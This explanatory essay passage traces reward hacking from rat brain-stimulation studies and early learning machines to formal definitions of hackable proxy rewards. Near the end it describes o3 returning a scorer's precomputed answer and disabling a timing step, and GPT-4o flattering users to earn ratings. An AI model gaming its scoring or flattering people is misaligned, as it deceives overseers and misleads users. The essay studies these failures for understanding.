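Olds (1958) reported in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that without current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening in the box. After that it pressed five times an hour or less. With a rewarding current the rate was at least 200 an hour, and at the most effective brain site it reached 7,000, or nearly two a second. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

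One test resembles the imaginary maze with the badly placed pressure plate. Olds put a rat that had gone 24 hours without food into a T-shaped maze with food at the end of each arm. The rat received the current at a point halfway down the right arm. It learned to go to that point, but always stopped there and never reached the food.

Some critics suspected that the current merely forced the rats' muscles to move. The maze results count against this, because a seizure would not take a rat through a maze. When the experimenter switched the current off, the first rat in the lever box pressed about seven more times and went to sleep, which also counts against the critics' explanation. The altered MENACE would have kept drawing blue beads for much longer.

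Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain, however, slowed down when they had the pedal all day. One that pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for an hour a day pressed only about 1,000 times when it had 24 hours.

The experimenters, not the rats, built the lever and connected it to the reward signal, just as someone would have to add the blue beads to MENACE. But the rats needed no new kind of learning to use the lever. They learned to press it for current much as Skinner's animals learned to work for food.

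### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised the general problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960. According to its summary, learning machines might develop unforeseen strategies faster than their programmers could follow. One of Wiener's examples was a machine that learns to play a war game. If the rules for victory do not match what a country wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival.

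Wiener also recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. He argued that people who start a machine too fast for them to interfere with should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September, in an article with the same title and the subtitle "A Refutation". He argued that a machine has no will of its own and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer supplied.

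Samuel's point about the will is sound, but it leaves Wiener's warning largely intact. The machine in the war game can ruin the country without a will, just by following scoring rules that people wrote. Similarly, without the fixed term for the lead in pieces, Samuel's own checkers program could have followed his instructions to a result he did not want, reducing its error to zero by giving every position the same score.

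They differed mainly over how much a programmer can foresee. In the survey he submitted that October, Minsky wrote that a computer can in a sense do "only what it is told to do", but that a programmer who doesn't know how to solve a problem can tell it to search through possible solutions. The programmer then supplies the search and the test for success without knowing what will pass the test. It is still possible to work out everything that could pass in noughts and crosses, but not in a war game.

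### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse and colleagues turned the question into mathematics. They compare a true reward, which represents what the designer wants, with a *proxy*, which is the reward that the learner receives. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and J is the average total reward that a policy earns. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some A and B for which

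J_true(A) < J_true(B) and J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B).

In other words, a learner could switch from B to A, improve its score and do worse at what the designer wanted.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. This incomplete proxy is safe because it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, however, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms.

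If the learner can choose its actions with any probabilities, almost every proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies as the true reward does and when one of the two rewards is constant. This is because a policy's value under each reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Outside those two exceptions, some small change in the probabilities raises one sum and lowers the other.

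MENACE chose its moves with probabilities, so this result applies to it fairly directly. Its beads allow only fractions, but fractions can come as close as necessary to any probability. If the designer values a win at 1, a draw at 0 and a loss at −1, the bead rewards of 3, 1 and −1 rank policies in the same order, and no gaming is possible against a fixed opponent. But if the designer wants above all not to lose, the rewards can favour a policy that the designer likes less. A policy that wins 60% of games and loses 40% receives an average of 1.4 beads per game, while one that always draws receives 1.

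BOXES used fixed tables of lefts and rights, so it had only finitely many policies. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues give a more encouraging result, that whatever the true reward, some proxy cannot be gamed and is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, which rules out sets whose policies differ along only one line. For example, if there are only two policies, a proxy that ranks them correctly is equivalent to the true reward, one that reverses them can be gamed, and one that ranks them as equal is constant.

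The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but the designer may not have picked it. If the designer of BOXES wants a steady pole, a table that holds it upright for nine seconds is better than one that swings it wildly for ten. The failure signal ranks the second table higher, so it is hackable for that purpose. A small set of policies helps mainly because someone can check it. The cleaning robot's eight policies give 28 pairs to compare, whereas BOXES has about 10¹³⁵ pairs.

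Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because a single badly ranked pair is enough even if no learner would ever encounter it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead starts with proxies that correlate with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, and defines reward hacking as when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earned.

Some of Brooks's MENACE runs may count as reward hacking. In those runs, training against a random player left the machine worse against a perfect player than it had been before training. Here the untrained machine is the base policy, results against a random player are the proxy, and results against a perfect player are the true reward. The runs qualify if the two sets of results correlate for the untrained machine, which is plausible. The case is mild because Brooks chose the training opponent and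 the learning was noisy, but it is the closest thing to an observed case of reward hacking among these machines.

A simulation can also mislead a learner whose reward is correct. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines *model exploitation* as a case where one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. A table of pushes that took advantage of a simulated cart's lack of friction would be an example. For model exploitation, even a finite set of policies does not guarantee that a safe alternative exists.

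### Two cases from 2025

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published by the evaluation group METR in 2025, describes a learner that did have a route to the judge. METR asked o3, an OpenAI language model, to write a fast program for a numerical task. The scoring code ran alongside the model's program. In one attempt, the model's program searched the computer's memory of running functions, found the correct answer the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled a step that the timer relied on.

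The score here was close to the goal, since METR wanted a fast, correct program and measured both speed and correctness. This did not prevent gaming once the program could access the answer and the timer. Nobody could have listed the model's actions in advance, because it could write any code. METR found gaming in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of research tasks and in under 1% on a larger set. It suggested the difference might arise because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks.

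In the other case, which involved no tampering, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The model could not press the thumbs-up button itself and could only influence the person who did, as SNARC could only influence its operator through the lights.

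The score was no longer as close to the goal, because people sometimes approve of answers that don't help them. People were also watching the model, and some of OpenAI's testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the ratings and the other tests looked good and the company released the update.

### Is it fair to call the old machines safe?

A historian might object that this comparison reads a modern worry into the past. Minsky and Michie wanted to find out whether a machine could learn at all, not to prevent it from tampering with its reward. Nobody at the time would have considered it a strength of MENACE that its matchboxes could not add beads to themselves.

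The objection is right about the designers' intentions. "Safe" suggests a precaution, and there is no evidence of one in SNARC, MENACE or BOXES. Their limits came from the materials and the tasks. But whether an action can reach the reward depends on the wiring, in 1961 as now. The altered MENACE needs only blue beads and an operator who follows the rules, and Michie had both.

Some of this worry dates back to around 1960. Samuel described the useless solution to his scoring problem in 1959, Wiener published his warning in 1960, and Minsky wrote in 1961 that a machine's values might drift. Minsky also began his survey with an imaginary visitor who hears both that machines must be restrained and that they are hopelessly literal-minded. He did not connect the two complaints, although Wiener's warning was about a literal-minded machine with a badly chosen score.

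The objection limits what we can conclude from the absence of reported gaming. Michie plotted wins, draws and losses, and Michie and Chambers reported how long the pole stayed up. These measurements track the same signal the machines learned from, so they would have looked just as good if a machine had been gaming it.
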